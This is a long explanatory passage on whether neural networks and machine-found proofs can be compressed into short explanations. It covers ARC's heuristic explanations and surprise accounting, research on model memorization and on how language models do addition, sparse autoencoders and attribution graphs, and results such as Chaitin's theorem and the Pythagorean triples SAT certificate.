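The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, thinks proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations instead. These give a best guess, on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out.

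Mathematicians often reason like this informally. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0s, but anyone who treats the digits as random will guess a tenth. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to make such reasoning precise, partly because they hoped to apply it to neural networks.

In the example with 10,000 small errors, a heuristic explanation would estimate the total at about 1, not 100. ARC tried this on the networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Its explanation roughly follows the proof that guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy, but estimates the errors where the proof has to assume the worst. The result is much closer to the true accuracy, but the estimate can be wrong. If training had given all 10,000 errors the same sign, the estimate would still be about 1 until someone noticed the pattern.

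ARC grades these explanations by surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains.

The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits. The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems once we accept the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed two halves of seven AND or OR gates each, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Each further observation about the circuit changes the total:

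| What the explanation has noticed | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, every output is like a coin toss that came up TRUE, so accounting for 256 outputs takes 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four inputs, so once we know that the last gate is an OR, each output takes only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and hardly helps by itself. But together with the seven matched pairs of gates, it shows that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them must be TRUE and the final OR is always TRUE.

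The formula resembles the one for minimum description length, but it measures how well we can explain why this particular circuit behaves as it does. The shortest description of the circuit's outputs, "always TRUE", doesn't explain that. The scores also depend on what counts as random. Counting the final gate as one bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely, and there is no agreed way to make such choices for circuits in general.

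### Networks with up to 432 weights

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* applied surprise accounting to small trained networks. The networks it discusses in detail are recurrent and output the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input. It makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC's researchers explained this accuracy by checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights (14 bits), making four further comparisons (4 bits), and noting two places where a pair of quantities agree to within one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits). The total surprise is about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make the quantities in each pair nearly equal.

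ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but not the next one it studied closely. That network has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. Some of its neurons track the largest number so far, and others track the largest when one recent number is left out. The researchers used this idea to design a somewhat larger network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design, or use what they had learned to calculate the trained network's accuracy.

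### Competing with random sampling

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) tried to formalize what a good heuristic estimate is. It ran into difficulties and suggested modelling the distribution of a network's internal activity instead. In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate how often a network fails is to run it on random inputs and count the failures. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets a program estimate this at least as accurately, with the same amount of computing, by reasoning from the network's structure.

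This would matter most for rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one case. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. The approach relies on ARC's broader conjecture that striking behaviour always has an explanation.

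By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that matched sampling on several mathematical problems with random ingredients. In May 2026, it released results for neural networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a program that tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from layer to layer without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the program sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. It could also sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30 percent. ARC has since announced a contest to improve these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

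These networks were untrained, however, so they contained no learned algorithm to explain. Training can make particular complicated correlations important, and the program would have to track the right ones. ARC hopes to find them by monitoring a network throughout its training. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher says that the organization doesn't yet fully understand any such non-trivial problem, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's new executive director sets aside six months mainly for finding explanations of this kind and using them to correct misaligned behaviour.

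Even if this research fully succeeds, people might not be able to read the explanations it produces. ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because it is meant for a program to use. An auditor would learn roughly how often the network fails, including on untested inputs, but not necessarily why.

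## How much of a large language model has been compressed so far

ARC has not yet fully explained a network with 432 weights, and a typical open language model has billions. Nobody can give a single percentage for how much of such a model has a short description. The share depends heavily on whether the model is recalling a fact or using a skill.

### Facts that cannot be shortened

Most facts don't follow from one another. For example, you can't work out one university's founding year from another's. Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that even a model that can narrow a founding year to between 1500 and 2025 must still store about nine bits to pick out the year.

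Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits a network can hold. They trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 symbols, each drawn from a list of 2,048. Each symbol carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. The sequences have no pattern to learn, so a network can give a particular sequence a higher probability only by memorizing it. If a trained network gives a sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, someone who has the network needs only 100 bits to write the sequence down, and the network must be storing the other 604.

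Morris and colleagues added up these savings and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Each weight took up 16 bits of memory. Using 32 bits instead raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

Other measurements are lower, and they vary with the material and the training. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on made-up biographies and measured about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits hardly changed this capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per weight, as *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) recounts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per weight for a test with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per weight for a small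 set of weights added to an existing model.

At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store 16 to 29 billion bits, or 2 to 3.6 gigabytes. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), a made-up biography of this kind contains about 47.6 bits of information besides the name. Even at the lower rate, the model could hold 336 million of these biographies, which would take more than ten years to read at one per second.

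This total is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in networks of at most about 20 million weights. It is also only an upper limit on what a model stores. Networks trained on ordinary text memorized particular passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to learn general patterns. Real models are far past that point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times what the model could store. Nobody knows how such a model divides its capacity between unrelated facts and general patterns.

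More recently, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a given number of random facts. They tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier researchers had, and found that the necessary width grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the network also has a table with a list of numbers for every person, place or relation in the data, and this table grew with the dataset in these experiments, so the result doesn't show that random facts take less space. When the facts followed rules, such as "if A is related to B, then B is related to A", the networks did use the rules to memorize more.

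For models of a given size, skills have also improved faster than factual knowledge. By one estimate, the ability that developers can fit into a given number of weights doubles about every three and a half months. Li asked open models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, and compared 100 models with known release dates. If knowledge had followed the same trend, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

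This limit matters less for an audit than its size suggests. A list of facts is long, but an auditor can easily understand each entry and check it without reading the others. Skills are harder to audit because many parts of the network combine to produce each answer.

### Two accounts of addition

Addition is a good test of whether researchers can compress a skill, because one line of code covers every case. But that line describes the task, not the model. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, got 80.5 percent right, and a Llama model with 8 billion weights got 98 percent. So `a + b` matches GPT-J's answers on only 80.5 percent of these sums.

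In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied what such models do instead. They ran an earlier Llama model of the same size on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. They found that a few attention heads carry the numbers to the end of the problem, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers are enough for each arithmetic operation.

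Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within some interval. For 226 − 68, many of these rules each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest, though no single rule gives the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

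A program sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into types of rule. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems where that rule applies by an average of 29 percentage points, from an initial 95 percent. This is good evidence that the rules matter, but they describe the neurons only roughly. The program assigned a neuron to a type if its activity overlapped with the rule by more than 60 percent, and some neurons don't respond to problems that fit their rule.

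The rules also don't explain the model's mistakes very well. Problems the model got wrong had, on average, more neurons whose rules applied than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. An auditor who had only the list of rules could not tell which sums the model would get wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a much shorter account. In GPT-J, the internal activity for a number is a list of 4,096 values. They approximated it with nine: the number itself, and a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The waves of period 10 encode the last digit, and those of period 2 encode whether the number is even or odd. Together these nine values form a kind of helix. In this account, to add a and b, attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers together, the middle layers turn them into the helix for a + b, and later layers read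 off the answer. This is the Clock that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network, applied to ordinary addition.

To test the account, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's activity for that number. Putting in all 4,096 values for the right number raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. Putting in only the nine-value helix version raised it by up to 7.21, so the helix holds most of what the model uses.

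The explanation is weakest at the middle step, where Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation. They suspect that the neurons use the same trigonometric identities as the small network. Their formulas for individual neurons' inputs preserved about 75 percent of performance. The helix also did worse than an ordinary statistical summary on three other tasks, including division and multiplication by 1.5.

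The two accounts can both be true, because the helix describes how the model represents numbers and the rules describe when single neurons respond. A neuron that responds to the wave with period 2 will look like a detector of even numbers, and one that responds to a wave with a long period will look like a detector of a range of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 in the inputs of the important neurons.

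Researchers disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one method. A model that carried out the Clock method perfectly would never make a mistake in addition, but these models do. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use in parallel. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tries to connect the two accounts by following addition through the layers of a Llama model.

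The helix has another advantage if the same description covers several skills. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained detectors for these waves on addition problems in a Llama model and found similar patterns when the model worked with hours, months and weekdays.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers found the helix because they knew which numbers to look for. For most text, nobody knows in advance what a model represents, and single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

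A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the internal activity at one layer, typically a few thousand numbers for each word.
2. They train a second network to turn these numbers into strengths for a much longer list of features. It sets nearly all the strengths to zero. One common version keeps only the largest, often between 32 and 150 of them.
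3. Each feature has its own fixed list of numbers. The second network multiplies each list by the feature's strength and adds up the results. Training makes this sum as close as possible to the original activity.
4. Researchers look at the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "words that start with S".

After this, an auditor can describe the activity for one word with about a hundred named features instead of thousands of unlabeled numbers. But for a layer with 4,096 numbers, a dictionary of one million features needs about 8.2 billion weights, more than many whole language models have, so the full description of one layer can be longer than that of the model.

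Sparse autoencoders also lose information. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied the method to GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activity of one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Later autoencoders reconstruct activity more accurately, but this hasn't reliably made their features more useful, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The review describes several persistent faults. When researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead. An auditor who relied on the first feature's name would miss some words that start with S.

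In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) sees auditing as one use for these tools.

### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at one layer but doesn't show how the model computed them. Researchers use transcoders to trace the computation. A transcoder also produces a few active features, but it learns to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input, as the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains. It can therefore replace the neurons.

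Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model at Anthropic produced one particular word:

1. They train a transcoder whose features can contribute to every later layer, and put the features in place of the model's neurons.
2. For the prompt they want to explain, they copy the attention patterns from the original model. They also add a correction at each layer, so that the output matches the original exactly.
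3. They draw a node for every active feature, every word of the prompt, every correction and every likely output. An arrow between two nodes shows how much one directly raises or lowers the other.
4. A program removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output.
5. A researcher names the remaining features, groups similar ones by hand, and tests the result by suppressing a group in the original model.

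One of their examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the graph estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. This broadly agrees with Nikankin and colleagues' account of many partial rules.

The graph also helps explain why a network needs so many rules. Each number adds its own contribution to a feature's input, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature is active on the first two problems, it must also be active on at least one of the last two, whose sums are 4 and 6. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model has to use a table of narrower cases.

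The graph matched the main structure of the model's computation but not every detail. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 to 9 in the last digit. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, the same reasoning predicted that it would add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

Each step has a drawback. Without the corrections, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out words that the original model predicted with more than 80 percent confidence. The corrections make the match perfect, but they are numbers with no explanation.

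An unpruned graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20 percent. The pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows to explain one word of output. Researchers then group the remaining nodes by hand to make the tidy diagrams they publish, and no automatic method has matched this manual grouping.

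The graphs also show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model's attention moved it, and for many prompts that is the main thing to explain. Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of those successes explains one answer to one prompt, so the figure doesn't mean that they had explained a quarter of the model.

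### Is there a long tail of special cases?

The pessimistic reading of these results is that much of a large model consists of special cases, so the first few explanations cover a lot of behaviour and each later one covers less. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that their findings about arithmetic may extend to other kinds of reasoning. Li notes that topics on the web follow a similar pattern, with a few common topics and many rare ones.

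Suppose a model has a million separate rules, and that the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The top 1,000 rules would cover 52 percent of cases, the top 10,000 would cover 68 percent, and the top 100,000 would cover 84 percent. Each additional 16 percentage points would require explaining ten times as many rules. The behaviour that worries auditors most may well be rare.

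Real models show some sign of such a division. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the part of a network that, at a given size, best reproduces the full model's output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the model's most likely next words. This result does not cover the less likely words, and a small part of a large network may still be too complicated for a person to follow.

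Optimists reply that a model may look like a collection of special cases only because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. The network that multiplies modulo a prime seemed to have no pattern until Nguyen reordered the numbers, and the helix replaced thousands of values with nine. Autoencoder features that change from one training run to the next are unlikely to be the model's natural units, which partly supports this reply. But their instability doesn't show that natural units exist, and even a better description would still need bits for unrelated facts.

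Researchers can also change the model to make it easier to describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments that train a language model together with its autoencoder and keep the features as distinct as possible, so that each internal state has only one description. As with networks trained to have mostly zero weights, this helps only if people are willing to use the altered model.

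Others hope AI systems will read the long description for us. Language models have written code that predicts which tokens attention heads attend to. They have also decompiled small networks that another model wrote, but have done much worse on trained networks. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this may no longer hold.

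An AI reader lets an auditor ask questions about an explanation that is too long to read, but it doesn't make the explanation shorter. The auditor then has to test the answers by experiment or trust them. Trusting them would be close to what Tymoczko objected to in his story about Simon.

The disagreement matters less to researchers who don't aim for a full account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes ambitious interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's mechanisms completely, from pragmatic interpretability, the attempt to help with particular safety tasks. A pragmatic researcher may need to explain only one behaviour, such as the model lying to a user. But if the model has many rare special cases, an explanation of how it usually lies can miss one of them.

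## Solutions for which no short explanation exists or can be found

An attempt to shorten a solution can fail because no short explanation exists, because one exists but nobody can find it, or because the explanation found is too hard for people to follow. Mathematicians have proved general theorems about the first two cases but not the third, since what people can follow depends on the concepts they have already learned.

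### Most strings have no shorter description

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and the proof needs only counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A description that is more than k bits shorter has at most n − k − 1 bits, and only 2^(n−k) − 1 strings are that short, including the empty one. Each description stands for one string, so fewer than 1 in 2ᵏ of the n-bit strings have such a description. With k = 20, this means that in any language, fewer than one string in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

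This doesn't settle the matter for programs, because very different programs can do the same thing. A random program might have a short equivalent even if its text doesn't compress. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) rules this out for reversible circuits, whose gates never lose information. If a circuit on n bits consists of L randomly chosen gates, then with high probability every equivalent circuit has at least about L/(n³ log n) gates. This holds until L is around 2ⁿ, so a random circuit can be very large and still have no drastically shorter version.

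A proof found by machine search isn't random in this sense. A fairly short program can go through all possible proofs in order of length and print the first valid one for a given theorem. That proof therefore has a description hardly longer than the theorem, but the program might take longer than the age of the universe to print it. An auditor needs a short description that someone can unpack in a reasonable time.

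### Proofs that have to be long

In 1936 Kurt Gödel showed that the length of a theorem's shortest proof can depend enormously on the axioms. An example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the sentence had such a short proof, one could use it to refute the sentence, and the axioms would contradict each other. So if the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true and its shortest proof has at least a googolplex symbols. A proof does exist, because one can list every shorter string and check that none proves the sentence.

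Yet the argument in the last paragraph is only a few lines long. It goes beyond Peano arithmetic only by assuming that the axioms are consistent. Anyone who accepts this as an extra axiom can replace the googolplex of symbols with a short proof.

Harvey Friedman later found examples that don't refer to proofs. One concerns sequences of trees, or branching diagrams, in which the kth tree has at most k + 10 vertices. Every long enough sequence of this kind contains a tree that fits inside a later one. The shortest proof of this theorem in Peano arithmetic has at least 2^(2^(2^...)) symbols, where the tower of exponents contains 1,000 twos. The theorem has a short proof in a stronger system that can also reason about sets of numbers.

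Another bound applies to resolution, the basic rule behind SAT solvers. From "A or B" and "not-A or C", resolution derives "B or C". The pigeonhole principle is that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes if each hole takes only one. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that the shortest resolution proof of this principle grows exponentially with n.

Stephen Cook had already found much shorter proofs by also allowing definitions of new variables, which make it possible to express a simple argument. The argument starts with n + 1 pigeons in n holes and removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole the removed pigeon left. This leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes, and repeating the step eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole.

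Each of these bounds therefore holds for only one proof system, and a new axiom or rule can remove it. Haken's bound doesn't apply to the usual format for large SAT certificates, which is essentially as powerful as resolution with definitions (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016, *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*).

### The Pythagorean triples certificate

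Heule and colleagues showed that if every positive whole number is coloured red or blue, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² will all have the same colour. A colouring that avoids this exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour those numbers, far too many to try. The program split the problem into a million cases and divided each of these further, and 800 processor cores took about two days to finish. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file that records only how the program divided the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. The file is about 3,000 times smaller than the proof, but it is no easier to understand.

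*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a stricter check, in which researchers regenerated the proof and ran it through a formally verified checker. This took 2,608 processor-days.

People can follow the last step of the argument. Once someone has chosen a colour for one suitable number, each of 2,304 numbers up to 7,824 has only one possible colour in a valid colouring. Two of them, 5,180 and 5,865, always share a colour. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², 7,825 must have the other colour. But 625 and 7,800 always have that other colour, and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so neither colour works for 7,825. Nobody has found a comparably short explanation of why those four numbers must be coloured this way.

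In *The Science of Brute Force* (2017), Heule and Kullmann use "alien" for a short, provable statement that has only very long proofs. They allow that someone might find a short proof that every colouring of the whole numbers eventually fails, but think a short proof of the exact limit is unlikely.

The first possibility came true nine years later. *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Leng, 2026) gives a short proof that every red-blue colouring of the whole numbers contains a Pythagorean triple of a single colour. Leng had first asked ChatGPT 6.0 Astra to settle the question for any number of colours. After ten hours it had neither proved nor disproved it, so Leng asked for a new proof for two colours, which it found.

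Leng writes the colours as +1 and −1. If a triple has colours x, y and z, then xy + xz + yz is 3 when all three are the same and −1 otherwise. In a colouring with no single-coloured triple, the sum is −1 for every triple, so its average over any collection of triples is also −1. Leng chooses a family of triples of the form 2mn, m² − n², m² + n², together with their multiples. Earlier theorems about functions that preserve multiplication show that, in the limit, none of the three products has a negative average. The three averages therefore can't add up to −1, which is a contradiction.

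*Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* (Xiao, 2026) cites a second proof from the same year, by Wesley, which uses only linear algebra and counting. The question is still open for three or more colours. Heule and Kullmann report that three colours are enough for the numbers up to 10 million, and suggest that people might never learn whether they are enough for all numbers.

Leng's argument does not produce the number 7,825, so it can't replace the certificate, just as Tao's theorem couldn't replace the discrepancy certificate. In both cases mathematicians found a short proof of a related statement by another route but left the certificate unchanged.

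### Schur's fifth number and chess endgames

In the 1910s Issai Schur proved that if m is large enough, any division of the whole numbers from 1 to m into k groups leaves at least one group containing two numbers (possibly equal) and their sum. The kth Schur number is the largest m for which some division avoids this. Schur's argument is short, but for five groups it shows only that the fifth Schur number is at most 325.

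The fifth Schur number is exactly 160, according to *Schur Number Five* (2017). The compressed proof takes up more than two petabytes, over 140 times as much as the compressed proof about Pythagorean triples. A formally verified checker took about 36 processor-years to check it, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019). No shorter proof seems to have appeared. *Combinatorics of Schur ultrafilters* (May 2026) still cites the 2017 computation, although it gives the value as 161 because it defines the number as the smallest m for which no valid coloring exists.

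Trimming is unlikely to help much with such certificates. Heule and Kullmann observe that these proofs usually need a large share of the original conditions, so listing the needed ones isn't very informative. They also say that hardly anyone has tried to understand the structure of these proofs, beyond removing redundant steps. Heule is less troubled by this than many mathematicians would be, and argues in Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025) that most of them overvalue understanding and undervalue trust.

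People have tried harder to extract rules from chess endgame tables. Such a table records the result of perfect play for every position with a few pieces. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate. A position is won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Tables for up to seven pieces fill about 18 terabytes in a widely used compressed format, and the longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves.

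The grandmaster John Nunn studied the endgame table for rook and pawn against rook and wrote *Secrets of Rook Endings*, which takes more than 300 pages to explain what he learned about an ending with only five pieces. Early programs that learned decision trees from smaller tables could classify positions correctly, but chess experts couldn't follow the trees. In the 1980s Alen Shapiro produced readable trees for an ending in which a pawn one step from promotion faces a rook. A chess expert first divided the problem into smaller, named questions, and the program then learned a small tree for each.

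These successes cover only small endings. A short program containing the rules of chess can regenerate any of the large tables, so they are compressible, but players still lack a short rule for those endings that they could apply at the board. Nobody has proved that no such rule exists, or that the two SAT certificates have no short equivalent.

### Why nobody can prove that most strings are incompressible

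In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin found a general obstacle to such proofs. For any consistent formal system whose proofs a computer can check, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove, of any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than L bits.

The proof is by contradiction. A program can go through all the system's proofs in order until it finds a proof that some string needs more than L bits, then print that string. Say the program takes 10,000 bits plus the bits needed to write down L. If L is one million, that adds 20 bits, for a total of 10,020. If the search succeeded, this 10,020-bit program would print a string that the system had proved needs more than a million bits. The system would have proved something false, and a computer could expose the contradiction by running the program, so the search never succeeds.

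Almost every string of two million bits needs a description of more than a million bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. By Chaitin's theorem, a consistent formal system that can itself be described in much less than a million bits can't prove this about any particular string. An auditor who has failed to find a short description therefore generally can't expect a proof that none exists. The theorem doesn't apply to every restricted description language. For example, a program can always find the smallest finite automaton equivalent to a given one.

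### Why small circuits are hard to find

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too much computing. A program that could always find the smallest circuit reproducing a network's outputs could also solve every problem people give to SAT solvers.

Any logical formula can be turned into a small network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. If the formula is never true, the network always outputs 0, and one can switch off every neuron without changing the output. If some inputs make it true, at least one neuron has to stay. Finding the smallest circuit therefore shows whether any input makes the formula true. No known method answers that question efficiently for every formula, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

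In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of this search are intractable for simple layered networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. Some more modest questions are easier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some programs can also be written so that no efficient method can uncover how they work, even with access to all the code.

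### How far the theorems reach

These results concern either the hardest possible cases or typical random objects. A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have many easy instances. SAT is the standard example of a problem with no known efficient general method, yet solvers now handle practical formulas with millions of conditions, according to *The Science of Brute Force*. Finding circuits could also be easier in practice than in the worst case. Researchers are still working on it, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

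The counting argument doesn't directly apply to a network that generalizes, because the network's behaviour isn't random. The network that learned to add modulo 113 was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 sums and got nearly all the others right. Almost the whole table can therefore be reproduced from the training program, the random starting point and those 30 percent, which together are about a third of the table's length. The behaviour of any network that generalizes well from a small share of its inputs can be compressed to some extent in the same way, but the shorter description may not be an explanation that anyone can read. This method doesn't work for unrelated facts that a network has memorized, and for those the counting argument is a good guide.

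Theorems that people care about aren't typical of true statements. Mathematicians choose problems partly because they expect the answer to have a reason behind it. Gödel, by contrast, constructed his sentence only so that it would have a long proof.

However, natural questions can also behave like random ones. Heule and colleagues noticed that their formula for Pythagorean triples resembled a random formula. All its conditions had the same length, their variables were distributed in a similar way, and an adjusted version of a strategy designed for random formulas worked best. The only symmetry to exploit in the problem is swapping the two colours. These features are a reason to doubt that the exact limit has a short proof, but they are only suggestive, because Leng found structure in the same problem when asking whether a limit exists at all.

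### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s hope of explaining networks depends on a much more optimistic view. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any mathematical fact that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. For instance, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits.

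The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them would. The chance that none would is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. A circuit that flips every bit does have the property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

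According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and either accepts or rejects them, with two properties:

- For every circuit with the coincidence, there is some reasonably short advice that makes the program accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as an explanation. "Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the advice's length, respectively, grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

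The figure of 99 percent makes the conjecture much weaker than a claim about proofs. ARC notes that with 100 percent it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts doubt. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that whenever a search like a SAT solver's has no solution, a reasonably short certificate can confirm it. ARC's checker is allowed some mistakes. If a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest, one expects only about one bad output, so the chance of none is about 37 percent. Pointing out the untouched bits makes the absence of bad outputs unsurprising, and the checker has to accept this as an explanation even though it doesn't prove that a particular circuit has none.

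The conjecture appears to be open. ARC suspects that if it is true, the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because there may be no way to rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular checker that probably works. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that a plausible extra assumption would strengthen the conjecture. Jacob Hilton of ARC says the conjecture makes sense only if very few random circuits have the property. He considers this very likely, but says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture otherwise.

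If the conjecture is false for a deep reason, ARC may give up its belief that networks have the kind of explanation it wants. Even if the conjecture is true, it bears only indirectly on networks, because it concerns one property of one type of circuit. ARC connects the two by analogy, arguing that it would be an outrageous coincidence for a trained network to make far fewer errors than a random one without some structure to account for it.

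Gowers's principle gives no reason to expect an explanation for the exact limits. If every two-colouring has to fail somewhere, it isn't surprising that the last one fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number.

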